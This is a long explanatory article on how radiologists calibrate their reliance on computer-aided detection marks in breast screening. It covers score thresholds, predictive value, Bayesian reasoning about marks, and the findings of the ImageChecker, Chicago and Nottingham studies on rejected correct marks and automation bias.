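# How radiologists calibrate their reliance on computer-aided detection: true marks, false marks and thresholds

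## How detection software marks images, and what calibrated reliance means

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a medical image that may show disease. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images, decides which marks to act on. Products exist for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), chest X-rays, and CT scans of the lungs and colon. The first ones for mammograms reached the market in 1998. The term covers both those early systems and current ones built on artificial intelligence.

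Much of the research concerns breast screening, in which a radiologist (the "reader") examines mammograms from women without symptoms and recalls those whose images look suspicious for further tests. Cancer is rare in this population. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies of AI on real screening mammograms, in which between 0.64% and 1.22% of examinations involved a cancer. Most of the women whose images carry a mark are therefore healthy, and a reader who accepts every mark sends many of them for needless tests. But the software is no help to a reader who rejects every mark. Calibrated reliance means following the software when, and only when, doing so improves the decision.

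### From a score to a mark

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears these products for sale, describes the usual steps in its 2022 guidance to manufacturers. The program first processes the image, for instance by filtering out noise or outlining the organ of interest. It then measures features of each region, such as its shape. A classifier, which can be anything from a single cut-off to a neural network, combines the features into a rating. Transpara, a mammography product tested in five of the seven studies in the Zeng review, uses deep learning trained on biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2024), it scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and the whole examination from 1 to 10.

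The software marks a finding only if its score exceeds a threshold, which manufacturers can set quite strictly. According to a 2018 FDA summary on the Innolitics website, an early version of Transpara marked only the most suspicious soft-tissue lesions, to keep false marks very rare. Readers could still point at another region and, if the program had a finding there, see how suspicious it was. The manufacturer Lunit (2026) notes in its product sheet that visible but unsuspicious lesions get no mark. So an unmarked region may well have a score below the threshold.

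A mark is true or false depending on where it sits. A common rule counts a mark as true if its centre falls inside the diseased area that a biopsy or a panel of experts has established; other rules require a certain overlap. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on the benefits and risks of the technology, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues count a cancer as missed if the software marks nothing or marks only other parts of the image. Readers can also respond to the wrong part of an image. The chapter describes an analysis of 5,839 reports that 50 readers had written on 59 cancer cases. By the researchers' criterion, about 13.5% of the recalls rested on a feature that was not the cancer. A study that counts only recalls would score these as successes because the women did have cancer.

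Products also differ in when the marks appear. In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the image alone before seeing the marks. In concurrent use, the marks are available throughout. Lunit's mammography program received US clearance in 2021 for second-reader use, according to Innolitics's summary, whereas radiologists may consult Transpara before, during or after their own reading. AuntMinnie's *CAD becomes a spell check for small polyps*, a trade-press article on CT scans of the colon, reports an expert's view that second-reader use raises sensitivity more but takes longer, while concurrent use can tempt radiologists to look only at the marks. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) also lists the size, shape and number of the marks, and what the reader knows about the kinds of abnormality the software targets, as influences on the reader.

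### Four outcomes and a moving threshold

Comparing the software's output with the truth gives four outcomes for each woman. A true positive is a cancer the software flags, and a false negative is a cancer it does not flag. A false positive is a healthy woman with a flag, and a true negative is a healthy woman without one. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that get a flag. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that get none, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that mark actual disease.

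An invented example shows how these quantities change together. A program that can run at either of two thresholds checks images from 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. A radiologist then reviews the program's flags, accepting 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

| Invented example: 10,000 women, 50 cancers | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 96% |
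| False-positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| True flags | 45 | 48 |
| False flags | 995 | 1,990 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Cancers among women without a flag | 5 of 8,960 | 2 of 7,962 |
| Cancers the reader recalls from the flags | 36 | about 38 |
| Healthy women the reader recalls from the flags | about 50 | about 100 |

Lowering the threshold adds 998 flags, of which only three (0.3%) are cancers. That is less than the 0.5% chance for a woman picked at random, because scores between the two thresholds are more common among healthy women than among women with cancer. After the reader dismisses some of the flags, the lower threshold leads to between two and three more detected cancers and about 50 more false recalls, or roughly 21 false recalls for each additional cancer. The calculation assumes that the reader still accepts 5% of false flags when there are twice as many. Real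 readers may become warier or tired, and only an experiment can show which.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, with one point for each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for chance. For ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, the FDA summary reports an AUC of 0.960 for Transpara and lists sensitivities of 97.4% at 70% specificity, 95.2% at 80%, and 80.8% at 97%. The same program can miss about one cancer in 40 or about one in five, depending on the threshold. The AUC doesn't show which threshold a hospital is using.

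It also does not give the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people examined who have the disease. The Transpara test set held 750 cancers in 5,730 examinations, about 13%. At 97% specificity, roughly 80% of the flags in such a set would be cancers. Among the 10,000 women in the example, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 40 true flags and 300 false ones, so the predictive value would be only about 12%. A radiologist who learned to use the software on a test set with many cancers will greatly overestimate how often its marks are cancers in screening.

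Reporting false negatives as a share of all examinations can also mislead, because hardly any examinations contain a cancer. Zeng and colleagues pooled results for Transpara at different cut-offs on its 10-point scale. False positives fell from 71.83% of all examinations at a cut-off of 3 to 10.77% at a cut-off of 9, while false negatives rose from 0.02% to 0.12%. In the Norwegian study by Larsen (2022), which the review includes, the software missed 212 cancers at a cut-off of 9, which is 0.17% of the 122,969 examinations but 22% of the 957 cancers.

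### When a recall is worth it

Counting errors does not say how many false recalls one more cancer is worth. For that, let *b* be the benefit of finding a cancer, *h* the harm of recalling a healthy woman, and *p* the probability that this particular woman has cancer. Recalling her brings an expected benefit of *p* × *b* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *h*. The recall is worthwhile if the benefit is the larger of the two, and rearranging the inequality gives the rule:

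recall if *p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that finding a cancer is worth 30 times the harm of a false recall. Recall is then justified when the chance of cancer is above 1/31, or about 3.2%. A reader who follows this rule perfectly will still recall many healthy women, because even a 4% chance of cancer justifies recall. A false recall is therefore not in itself a sign of poor judgment.

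The rule also helps in choosing a threshold. If the software recalled women without a reader, lowering the threshold would find three more cancers, which would justify 90 more false recalls, but it would cause 995. With a reader, lowering the threshold is worthwhile because it finds 2.4 more cancers, which justifies 72 more false recalls, and causes only about 50. The best threshold for the software alone is therefore not the best one for the software and reader together. According to Alberdi and colleagues, Sorkin and Woods made this general point in 1985 about people who monitor a display with a computer's help.

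To apply the rule, the reader needs *p*, which has to combine the mark with what the reader sees. Bayes' rule does this most simply with odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among women with cancer than among healthy women. In the example, the odds of cancer start at 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A flag at the higher threshold has a likelihood ratio of 90% / 10% = 9, which raises the odds to 9 to 199, a probability of 4.3%. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10% / 90%, or one ninth, which lowers the probability to about 0.06%.

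Now let the reader notice a faint distortion that is 16 times as common among women with cancer as among others. On its own, the distortion gives a probability of 7.4%. If the software's errors have nothing to do with the reader's, the two ratios multiply. With a mark on the spot the probability becomes 42%, and without one it falls to 0.9%, well under the bar of 3.2%. (Radiologists do not calculate like this at the workstation, and their estimates can land far from these figures.)

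The multiplication gives the wrong answer if the reader and the software tend to err on the same images. Suppose that for these faint distortions the software marks only 60% of the cancers and also marks 30% of the harmless look-alikes. A mark then has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 9, and the combined probability is 14%, not 42%. A missing mark has a ratio of 40% / 70%, which leaves the probability at 4.4%, still above the recall threshold. A reader who knows only the software's overall error rates would take the missing mark as reassurance and wrongly decide not to recall this woman.

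There is good evidence that errors do overlap in this way. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British study in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without an early CAD system, and found that reader and computer errors were strongly correlated. The software tended to mark cancers that readers recalled anyway, and to fail on most of those that readers missed. In the invented example, suppose the reader alone finds 40 of the 50 cancers and the software flags 45. If their errors were independent, the software would flag nine of the reader's ten misses. If all five of the software's misses fall among those ten, it flags only five of them, although its sensitivity is 90% in both cases. The chapter therefore advises designers to tune a program for the cancers that readers tend to miss, even where this does not improve its average accuracy. The data come from a system of the late 1990s,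 so the overlap may differ in size for deep learning, but sensitivity and specificity alone are not enough to determine it for any system.

### Measuring reliance

Three measures describe how a reader uses the software: the share of true marks they accept, the share of false marks they accept, and what they do where no mark appears.

Judging a reader's reliance requires both the share of true marks accepted and the share of false marks accepted. The reader in the example accepts 36 true marks and about 50 false ones, or 8.3% of all marks. A second reader who accepted 8.3% of marks at random would agree with the software just as often, but would find only about four cancers and make 82 false recalls, so overall agreement does not distinguish the two readers. Accepting a low share of true marks suggests under-reliance, in which the reader rejects correct output that would have improved the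 decision. If the share of false marks accepted is high, that suggests over-reliance, also known as automation bias, in which accepting the software's output leads the reader to make an error they would not have made alone. Proving either requires comparing the results with those of the same reader, or similar readers, working without the software, because some accepted marks will lie on things the reader would have acted on anyway.

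The software's influence is harder to observe at unmarked places, because when a reader passes over an unmarked cancer, nothing shows whether the missing mark affected the decision. Researchers usually compare the share of unmarked cancers that readers recall with and without the software. Alberdi and colleagues use "error of commission" for following a false mark and "error of omission" for failing to act on a problem because the software did not highlight it.

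By Bayes' rule, a missing mark from a sensitive program lowers the probability of cancer. The label of the early system in the British study was therefore too strict in warning users not to let the lack of a mark dissuade them from working up a finding. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that the advice to ignore missing marks is suboptimal, though simple. They also doubt that readers could follow it, because reactions to a missing mark may be involuntary. Second-reader use protects only partly against this influence, because a reader who knows that the marks are coming may settle on "no recall" more readily in the first look at an unclear case, and can then miss the cancer without ever having changed a decision. The simple instruction is probably still safer for findings that the reader has already judged suspicious, given how much the errors overlap.

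In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people who work with automated systems, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, which trust guides but workload, time and confidence in one's own skill also affect. A radiologist may think highly of a program and still be too busy to open its output. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They use "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone with the right amount of trust on average may have poor resolution, trusting the program equally on lesions it finds easily and on lesions it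 usually misses.

Wiard Jorritsma and colleagues at the University of Groningen applied these ideas to radiology in a 2015 review, which Health Imaging summarised. They treated the radiologist and the software as a diagnostic team, much like two radiologists who read the same image, and observed that the team does worse than its members' separate performance would suggest. They attributed this largely to trust. Radiologists who trust the software too little under-rely on it and waste part of what it can do, while those who trust it too much over-rely on it and make new errors.

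Later test data show the same kind of shortfall. In the study behind Lunit's 2021 clearance, 12 readers examined 240 mammograms. According to the summary at Innolitics, their AUC rose from 0.754 without the software to about 0.805 with it, while the software alone reached 0.863 on the same images. The readers would have ranked these cases better by adopting the program's scores outright. This was a laboratory exercise, so the gap may differ in a clinic.

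Jorritsma and colleagues suggested four ways to help radiologists calibrate their trust in the software: show its confidence in each mark, explain in general how it works and where it tends to err, give the reason for each mark, and report how well it has performed on each type of lesion. They acknowledged that the evidence for all four was circumstantial.

The suggestion to show confidence involves another meaning of "calibration", the statistical one. A score is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 30% of the regions with a score of 30% turn out to be cancer. Many CAD scores are not presented as probabilities. Lunit describes its 0-to-100 score as the AI's confidence, as distinct from the severity of the lesion, and Transpara's scores rise with suspicion but are not percentages. Converting such scores into true probabilities would not change the ROC curve if the cases stayed in the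 same order, because the curve depends only on that order, but it could change how a reader responds to a mark. A reader who takes a score of 90 to mean a 90% chance of cancer will over-rely on it if the real figure in screening is 12%, but one who has learned how often a score of 90 turns out to be cancer can use the uncalibrated score well.

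## American mammography from 1998: many false marks and rejected cancers

ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology, was the first widely used CAD system for mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998. It digitized each film mammogram and displayed its marks on the digital image. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009) report in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* that the FDA required second-reader use on digital mammograms.

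Radiologists adopted CAD slowly until insurers paid for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists read less than 5% of US screening mammograms with CAD in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2017) reports surveys of random samples of facilities. Among those with digital equipment, 91.4% used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, although the researchers had expected a decline after several unfavourable studies.

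Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, quotes the statistician Donald Berry on four reasons for CAD's popularity, none of which depends on the software finding additional cancers. Manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography equipment, Medicare paid $16.50 per examination in 2008, radiologists found the marks reassuring, and the marks might help in a malpractice suit.

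### A gain in Texas and its absence elsewhere

The early clinical evidence was encouraging. In a study published in 2001, Freer and Ulissey used ImageChecker on 12,860 women at a breast centre in Plano, Texas. One of two experienced radiologists read each mammogram without the marks and then immediately looked again at the marked areas. Oncology News International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%* reports that, of the 49 cancers found, the radiologist and the software both picked out 32, the radiologist alone found nine, and the radiologist found the other eight only with the help of the marks. The marks thus raised the number of detected cancers by 19.5%, from 41 to 49, and all eight additional cancers were at an early stage. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

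According to Nover and colleagues, the Plano radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Nearly all the marks were false, so this rate doesn't by itself show under-reliance. With the marks, the radiologists recalled roughly 150 more women, of whom eight had cancer, or one in 19. Without the marks, they had found 41 cancers among about 840 recalled women, or one in 20. If they had simply become less strict, we would expect cancer in a smaller share of the additional women, so the marks probably helped them choose whom to recall. If one cancer found is worth 30 false recalls, as in the earlier invented example, the additional recalls were well worth making. But the 49 cancers exclude any whose correct mark the radiologist rejected, so the study shows only what the radiologists gained from the marks.

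Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues then studied ordinary practice. They used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally supported network that links mammograms to cancer registries, so they could count cancers diagnosed within a year of a negative reading as well as those the radiologists found. Their first study, published in 2007, covered 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. Specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 cancers occurred among the women screened with CAD, and chance could easily explain the rise. The team estimated that CAD led to about 157 additional recalls for each additional cancer detected, compared with 19 in Plano.

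Fenton told Yee that this first study covered a small number of facilities when they first adopted CAD. The team's larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), used more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that 25 of the 90 facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. After adjustment for patient differences, the odds ratio for specificity was 0.87, so a healthy woman's odds of getting a negative result were 13% lower with CAD. If specificity is 92% without CAD, it falls to about 91% with it, consistent with the typical rise in false positives from 8% to 9% that Yee reports. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.06 and not statistically significant.

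Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms, which had by then replaced much of the film. They compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 against 129,807 read without it, and found that CAD did not improve accuracy on any measure. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software does not explain the result. They also analyzed 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without.

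| Practice study | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, 2007 (seven facilities, before and after) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all 271 radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

The last row suggests that CAD may have made some readers miss more cancers. Lehman and colleagues point to earlier research in which radiologists were less likely to act on visible lesions that the software had not marked. They also advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. These radiologists read few mammograms without CAD (the median radiologist used it for 93%), and they may have used it more for difficult cases. In a 2015 commentary on the results, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop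 paying for the software (reported in The Hospitalist, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, 2015).

### Why the early and later results differ

Some of the early optimism came from studies that ran the software on old mammograms and counted how many missed cancers it marked, without testing how readers respond to marks. Nover and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have reduced those misses by 77%. CAD would achieve that reduction only if radiologists accepted every correct mark, including those on lesions they had already looked at and dismissed.

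The Plano study did involve readers, but its gain rests on eight cancers. With so few, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 38%. AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reports a talk by Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, who had pooled seven large studies in which the same radiologist read each mammogram first without and then with the marks. Relative to the reading without marks, sensitivity rose by an average of 9.3%, about half the gain in Plano, and the recall rate rose by 12.4%. The positive predictive value hardly changed, from 5.0% to 4.9%.

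This design can also bias the results, in either direction. Radiologists who expect marks may do the first reading less carefully, and the marks then get credit for cancers that a careful reader would have found anyway. Or radiologists may read with unusual care because colleagues will see the results, which leaves fewer missed cancers for the marks to point out. Nishikawa said that it is impossible to tell from the published studies whether either bias was present.

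He objected more strongly to studies that compare the cancer detection rate before and after a facility adopts CAD. Suppose 100 new cancers appear every year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but find those 20 the following year. They then find 100 cancers a year, 80 new and 20 missed the year before. If CAD halves the misses, they find 110 in its first year, 90 new and 20 missed the year before. From the second year on, only ten remain from the year before, so the total returns to 100, even though CAD still brings ten diagnoses forward by a year.

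Nishikawa's objection is a sound explanation of why the detection rate might stay flat. It also applies to sensitivity as Lehman and colleagues measured it, because they counted a cancer as missed only if it was found within 12 months and before the next screening. A cancer that a radiologist overlooked one year and found at the next screening did not count as a miss, although CAD is meant to prevent such oversights. But if CAD were leading to earlier diagnoses, the cancers should be smaller and at an earlier stage, as Nishikawa himself said. In Fenton's 2011 data, Yee reports, the average invasive tumour measured 18.6 mm before CAD and 19.4 mm after it, and the share at stage 1 went from 60% to 58%. Lehman and colleagues also did not find that fewer cancers came to light between screenings when CAD was used. The rate was 0.76 per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.62 without, a difference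 that could be due to chance. Nishikawa's objection therefore does not show that CAD was helping in ordinary practice.

Fenton suggested to Yee that doctors in daily practice may not use the software as designed, whereas those in a study follow a protocol. Nishikawa described how this might happen, with a radiologist taking a cursory look at the mammogram, checking the marks and then making the final reading. The marks would partly replace the radiologist's own search instead of adding to it. This could explain why supervised studies found a gain and others did not, although none of the practice studies recorded how radiologists looked at the images.

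In British screening, two people usually read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a large randomised trial, tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two. It concluded that this could be an alternative to double reading, which had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 97.4%. This result is more favourable than the American ones, but the trial compared CAD with a second reader, whereas American practices typically added CAD to a single reader.

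### The Chicago experiment

Practice data show whether CAD changed the results, but not which marks the readers rejected. To examine this, Nishikawa and colleagues gave eight radiologists 300 film mammography examinations (*Clinically missed cancer*, 2012). In 66 of the examinations, radiologists in the clinic had missed a cancer that at least one of two radiologists could see in hindsight. The other 234 were from women who had remained free of cancer for at least two years. The eight readers recorded where they saw anything suspicious and how confident they were that the woman needed further tests. They then looked at the marks from a CAD system that had been state of the art in 2003 and rated the case again.

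Health Imaging's *AJR*, a news report on the study, gives the averages. Sensitivity rose from 55% to 61%, a relative gain of about 10%, and the number of women recalled rose from 76 to 86, or about 12%. An overall accuracy score, based on the location of each finding and the reader's confidence, rose from 0.641 to 0.659 (p = 0.06). This is at best suggestive evidence that CAD made the readers better overall, and not just more willing to recall.

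The readers made little use of the software's correct marks. The 66 examinations contained 69 cancers, of which the average reader found about 38 unaided and missed about 31. The software correctly marked 13 of those 31 and left the other 18 unmarked. On average, readers accepted 3.75 of the 13 correct marks and rejected 9.25, or 71%. Accepting all 13 would have raised sensitivity to about 74%.

The readers were still much better than chance at telling true marks from false ones. According to *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, a Diagnostic Imaging article on a 2006 presentation of the same experiment, there were about two false marks per examination. Recalls among the 234 healthy women rose from 76 to 85 after the readers saw the marks. The readers had initially not recalled the other 158 healthy women, who had roughly 316 false marks in total. If each of the nine additional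 recalls came from one false mark, the readers accepted about 3% of these marks, compared with 29% of the true marks on cancers they had missed.

Whether the readers were too strict depends on how many false recalls are acceptable for each additional cancer found. They made nine additional false recalls and found 3.75 additional cancers, or 2.4 false recalls per cancer. Had they recalled every woman with a mark, they would have found up to 9.25 more cancers and made at most 149 more false recalls, about 16 per cancer. If finding one more cancer justifies 30 false recalls, that would have been the better policy, and the readers clearly under-relied on the software for this set of images.

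Other radiologists have responded more strongly to marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 mammograms from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the recall rate for women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. All 19 radiologists recalled more women with CAD, and 17 found more cancers. The relative gain in sensitivity was about three times that in Chicago, but the increase in false recalls was also large.

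### How many false marks for one useful mark

More than one in five women in the Chicago set had cancer, an unusually high proportion. In screening, a mark rarely reveals a cancer the reader has missed. Yeager (2012), in *In CAD We Trust?*, reports Nishikawa's calculation for 1,000 screened women. They have about four cancers, of which a radiologist may miss one. The software makes about 0.5 false marks per image, or two per standard four-image examination, for a total of 2,000. If the software marks the missed cancer at all, the reader has to pick out that mark from about 2,000 false ones.

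Lehman and colleagues reach a similar figure by assuming that CAD improves sensitivity by 20%, which they call the most optimistic view. The Plano and Chicago results allow two more rough estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | False marks per mark on a cancer the reader missed |
|---|---|
| Yeager: one missed cancer per 1,000 women, which the software marks | about 2,000 |
| Lehman and colleagues: a 20% gain in sensitivity | 2,000 to 4,000 |
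| Plano: eight additional cancers in 12,860 women, assuming two false marks each | about 3,200 |
| Yeager's figures, if the software marks 13 of every 31 missed cancers, as in Chicago | about 4,800 |

The Plano estimate is probably somewhat high, because it leaves out correct marks that the radiologists rejected. The last estimate may also be too high, because the Chicago cancers were hard to see and the software may mark a larger share of the cancers that radiologists ordinarily miss. A few thousand is a reasonable figure for software of this generation.

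With one useful mark for every 2,000 false ones, a mark on a spot the reader has already passed over has odds of 1 to 2,000 of being a cancer. If finding one cancer is worth 30 false recalls, a recall is justified only when the odds reach 1 to 30, so the second look must find something about 67 times as common at true marks as at false ones. The Chicago readers accepted true marks only about ten times as often as false ones. If they behaved the same way in screening, they would make roughly 200 false recalls for each additional cancer. They would have to be much stricter in the clinic and would reject even more of the correct marks, so a 71% rejection rate can be too high in a test full of cancers but too low in screening.

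The Plano radiologists nonetheless made only about 18 false recalls per additional cancer, most likely because some of the cancers they had missed were oversights, obvious once a mark drew attention to them. The marks could reveal few cancers of that kind in the Chicago study, because they could help only when a reader missed a cancer that another radiologist had already missed in the clinic.

### Why readers rejected correct marks

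The rarity of correct marks could by itself explain much of the rejection. Radiologists who dismiss thousands of false marks in their daily work may be just as strict in an experiment, where that strictness is no longer appropriate. But rarity does not explain why they accept some correct marks and reject others.

The lesion's appearance helps explain that. A standard mammogram shows each breast from two angles. When a cancer was visible in both views but the software marked it in only one, the Chicago readers were twice as likely to reject the mark, Diagnostic Imaging reports. Nishikawa noted that these cancers are often very subtle, while those marked in both views tend to be more conspicuous. Readers may also have taken the missing mark as evidence against cancer. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the software's marks weren't assigned at random.

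If readers did treat the missing mark as evidence against cancer, they probably gave it too much weight. In a study of digital mammograms that Stamatia Destounis of the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic presented at the same meeting, the software marked 65% of masses in only one view. It marked 90% of calcifications (tiny deposits of calcium that can accompany an early cancer), but only 61% of masses and 44% of architectural distortions, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape. A missing mark is therefore fairly strong evidence against cancer when a reader is judging calcifications, but weak evidence when judging a distortion. Readers who know only that the software finds 74% of cancers overall will trust it too little on calcifications and too much on distortions.

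The British study *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) used a later version of ImageChecker that drew a larger mark where its score was higher. Eight trained readers examined mammograms from 1996, first alone and then with the marks. The analysis included 315 women who had a cancer then or later and 861 healthy women. ImageChecker put at least one mark on 64% of the healthy women's mammograms. Readers recalled 7% of the healthy women with a mark and 2% of those without one.

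Among the women with cancer, the British readers recalled 82% of those with a mark on the right spot and only 15% of the others. The 82% is not directly comparable with the 71% rejection rate in Chicago, because it includes cancers that the readers had found before seeing any marks, whereas the Chicago rate covers only cancers that the reader had missed. Of the 119 correctly marked British cancers, the original readers in 1996 had already detected 80. The other 39 came to light later and are more like the Chicago cancers. The readers failed to recall 22 of the 119, so they could have passed over as many as 22 of these 39, or 56%.

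The British figures also suggest that readers may have recalled some women with cancer because of a false mark rather than because they saw the cancer. Of the 85 women with cancer whose only marks lay elsewhere on the mammogram, the readers recalled 21 (25%). Of the 108 with no mark, they recalled eight (7%).

When a mark pointed to a mass, readers recalled more women if the mark was large. For masses that were cancers, they recalled 94% of those with a large mark and 71% of those with a small one. Among healthy women, the figures were 10% and 5%. Calcifications in women with cancer did not follow this trend. Readers recalled 68% of those with large marks and 79% of those with small ones, though the numbers were very small. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that readers may have thought calcifications needed a biopsy whatever the size of the mark.

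Readers may have understood the size of a mark as a measure of confidence and adjusted their reliance to it, but the features that raised the software's score could also have made the lesion look more suspicious to them. Gilbert and colleagues argue against this second explanation because mark size was unrelated to tumour size, though a small tumour can look very suspicious. They acknowledge that a proper test would show readers the same images again with marks of a single size.

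The third explanation is that radiologists learned to distrust CAD because of its false marks. Nishikawa told Yeager that radiologists often think CAD marks too much and yet misses suspicious areas. The second complaint arises partly because developers design the software to mark cancers but not the harmless areas that catch a radiologist's eye. A radiologist who sees no mark on such an area may conclude that the software would also miss a real cancer.

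Experience does little to correct this distrust. The British readers averaged more than 5,000 mammograms a year each. At Yeager's rates, such a reader would see about 10,000 false marks a year and five marks on cancers the reader had missed. A reader who rejects one of those five learns of the error only when the cancer appears later, and may never find out that the software had marked it. Nishikawa and colleagues estimated that a radiologist might need to read several thousand screening mammograms before finding CAD useful. Nishikawa therefore recommended that facilities review the cancers they had missed and check which ones the software had marked. He was also interested in a Dutch system that hid its marks until the reader clicked on a suspicious area.

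None of these studies isolated distrust as a cause of rejected marks, which would require varying the number of false marks while keeping the true ones the same. The Chicago readers did not ignore true and false marks alike, as they would have if they had distrusted the software completely. Health Imaging reports that less experienced readers relied on CAD more and ignored fewer correct marks, which would fit if distrust builds up with exposure to false marks. But the cancers these readers miss may also be more obvious, and so easier to recognise once marked, or the readers may have less confidence in their own judgment. The subtlety of the lesions has the most direct support as a reason for rejecting particular marks, and their rarity in screening is a plausible reason for the general strictness. Radiologists also reject correct marks on chest X-rays.

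### From the study to the clinic, and from old software to new

Nishikawa and colleagues acknowledged that cancer was far more common in their experiment than in clinical work, that their eight readers may not have been typical, and that every cancer was one a radiologist had already missed. The readers also recalled women more often. Without CAD, they recalled 76 of the 234 healthy women, or 32%, whereas about 9% of all examinations led to a recall in the data of Lehman and colleagues. A recall in an experiment sends no one for further tests, and readers who expect many cancers will recall more women.

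These differences bias the result in both directions. Readers who recall freely in an experiment should accept more marks than they would at work, so the clinical rejection rate could be higher than 71%. But some of the cancers that busy radiologists overlook in the clinic are easy to recognise on a second look, which would make the clinical rate lower. The 71% figure is therefore good evidence that radiologists can reject correct marks even after looking at them, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often they do so in practice.

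It is an even poorer guide to current AI, because newer programs can run with far fewer false marks. In Zeng and colleagues' pooled results, Transpara at a cut-off of 9 wrongly flagged about 11% of all examinations, while the software in the British study put at least one mark on 64% of healthy women. Suppose again that a radiologist misses one cancer in 1,000 women and that the software flags it. There are then about 110 false flags for the one useful flag, rather than 2,000 or more. If 30 false recalls per cancer are acceptable, the radiologist can justify a recall by finding a feature on the second look that is only about four times as common among true flags as among false ones. A radiologist who learned to dismiss nearly every ImageChecker mark would need to unlearn that habit with the newer programs.

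Cancers that readers miss are still rare with the new software, however. A reader who misses one cancer per 1,000 women screened still reads 1,000 examinations, on average, for each missed cancer that the software could reveal. Even an accurate program may not flag that cancer, because the program and the reader may miss some of the same ones. The ImageChecker results do not show how large that overlap is today, or how readers respond to a program that leaves most examinations unmarked.

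## Experiments with missing and false marks

Because newer programs leave most examinations unmarked, how readers respond to a missing mark matters more than it did with ImageChecker. This is hard to study in ordinary screening. If 0.5% of women have cancer and a program misses a tenth of the cancers, a miss occurs in only one examination in 2,000. Researchers therefore collect many of a program's errors in one test set and compare how readers judge the images with and without its output.

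### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, judged them again with Lunit's program, which marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The University of Nottingham team published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026.

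The set contained 40 cancers, of which the program marked 26 and missed 14. It also contained 20 healthy women, 14 with false marks and six without. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it, or from ten women recalled to five or six.

Readers made fewer false recalls with false marks than without them. Among the 14 healthy women who had false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the program, and two did so with it.

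The low scores may explain this. A reader who is worried about a spot may take a score of 35 out of 100 as a sign that the program found little cause for suspicion. A false mark with a score of 90 could well have had the opposite effect. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the result as a sign that radiologists' scepticism towards marks is reasonably well calibrated. That is generous, since the median reader still recalled more than eight of the 14 healthy women.

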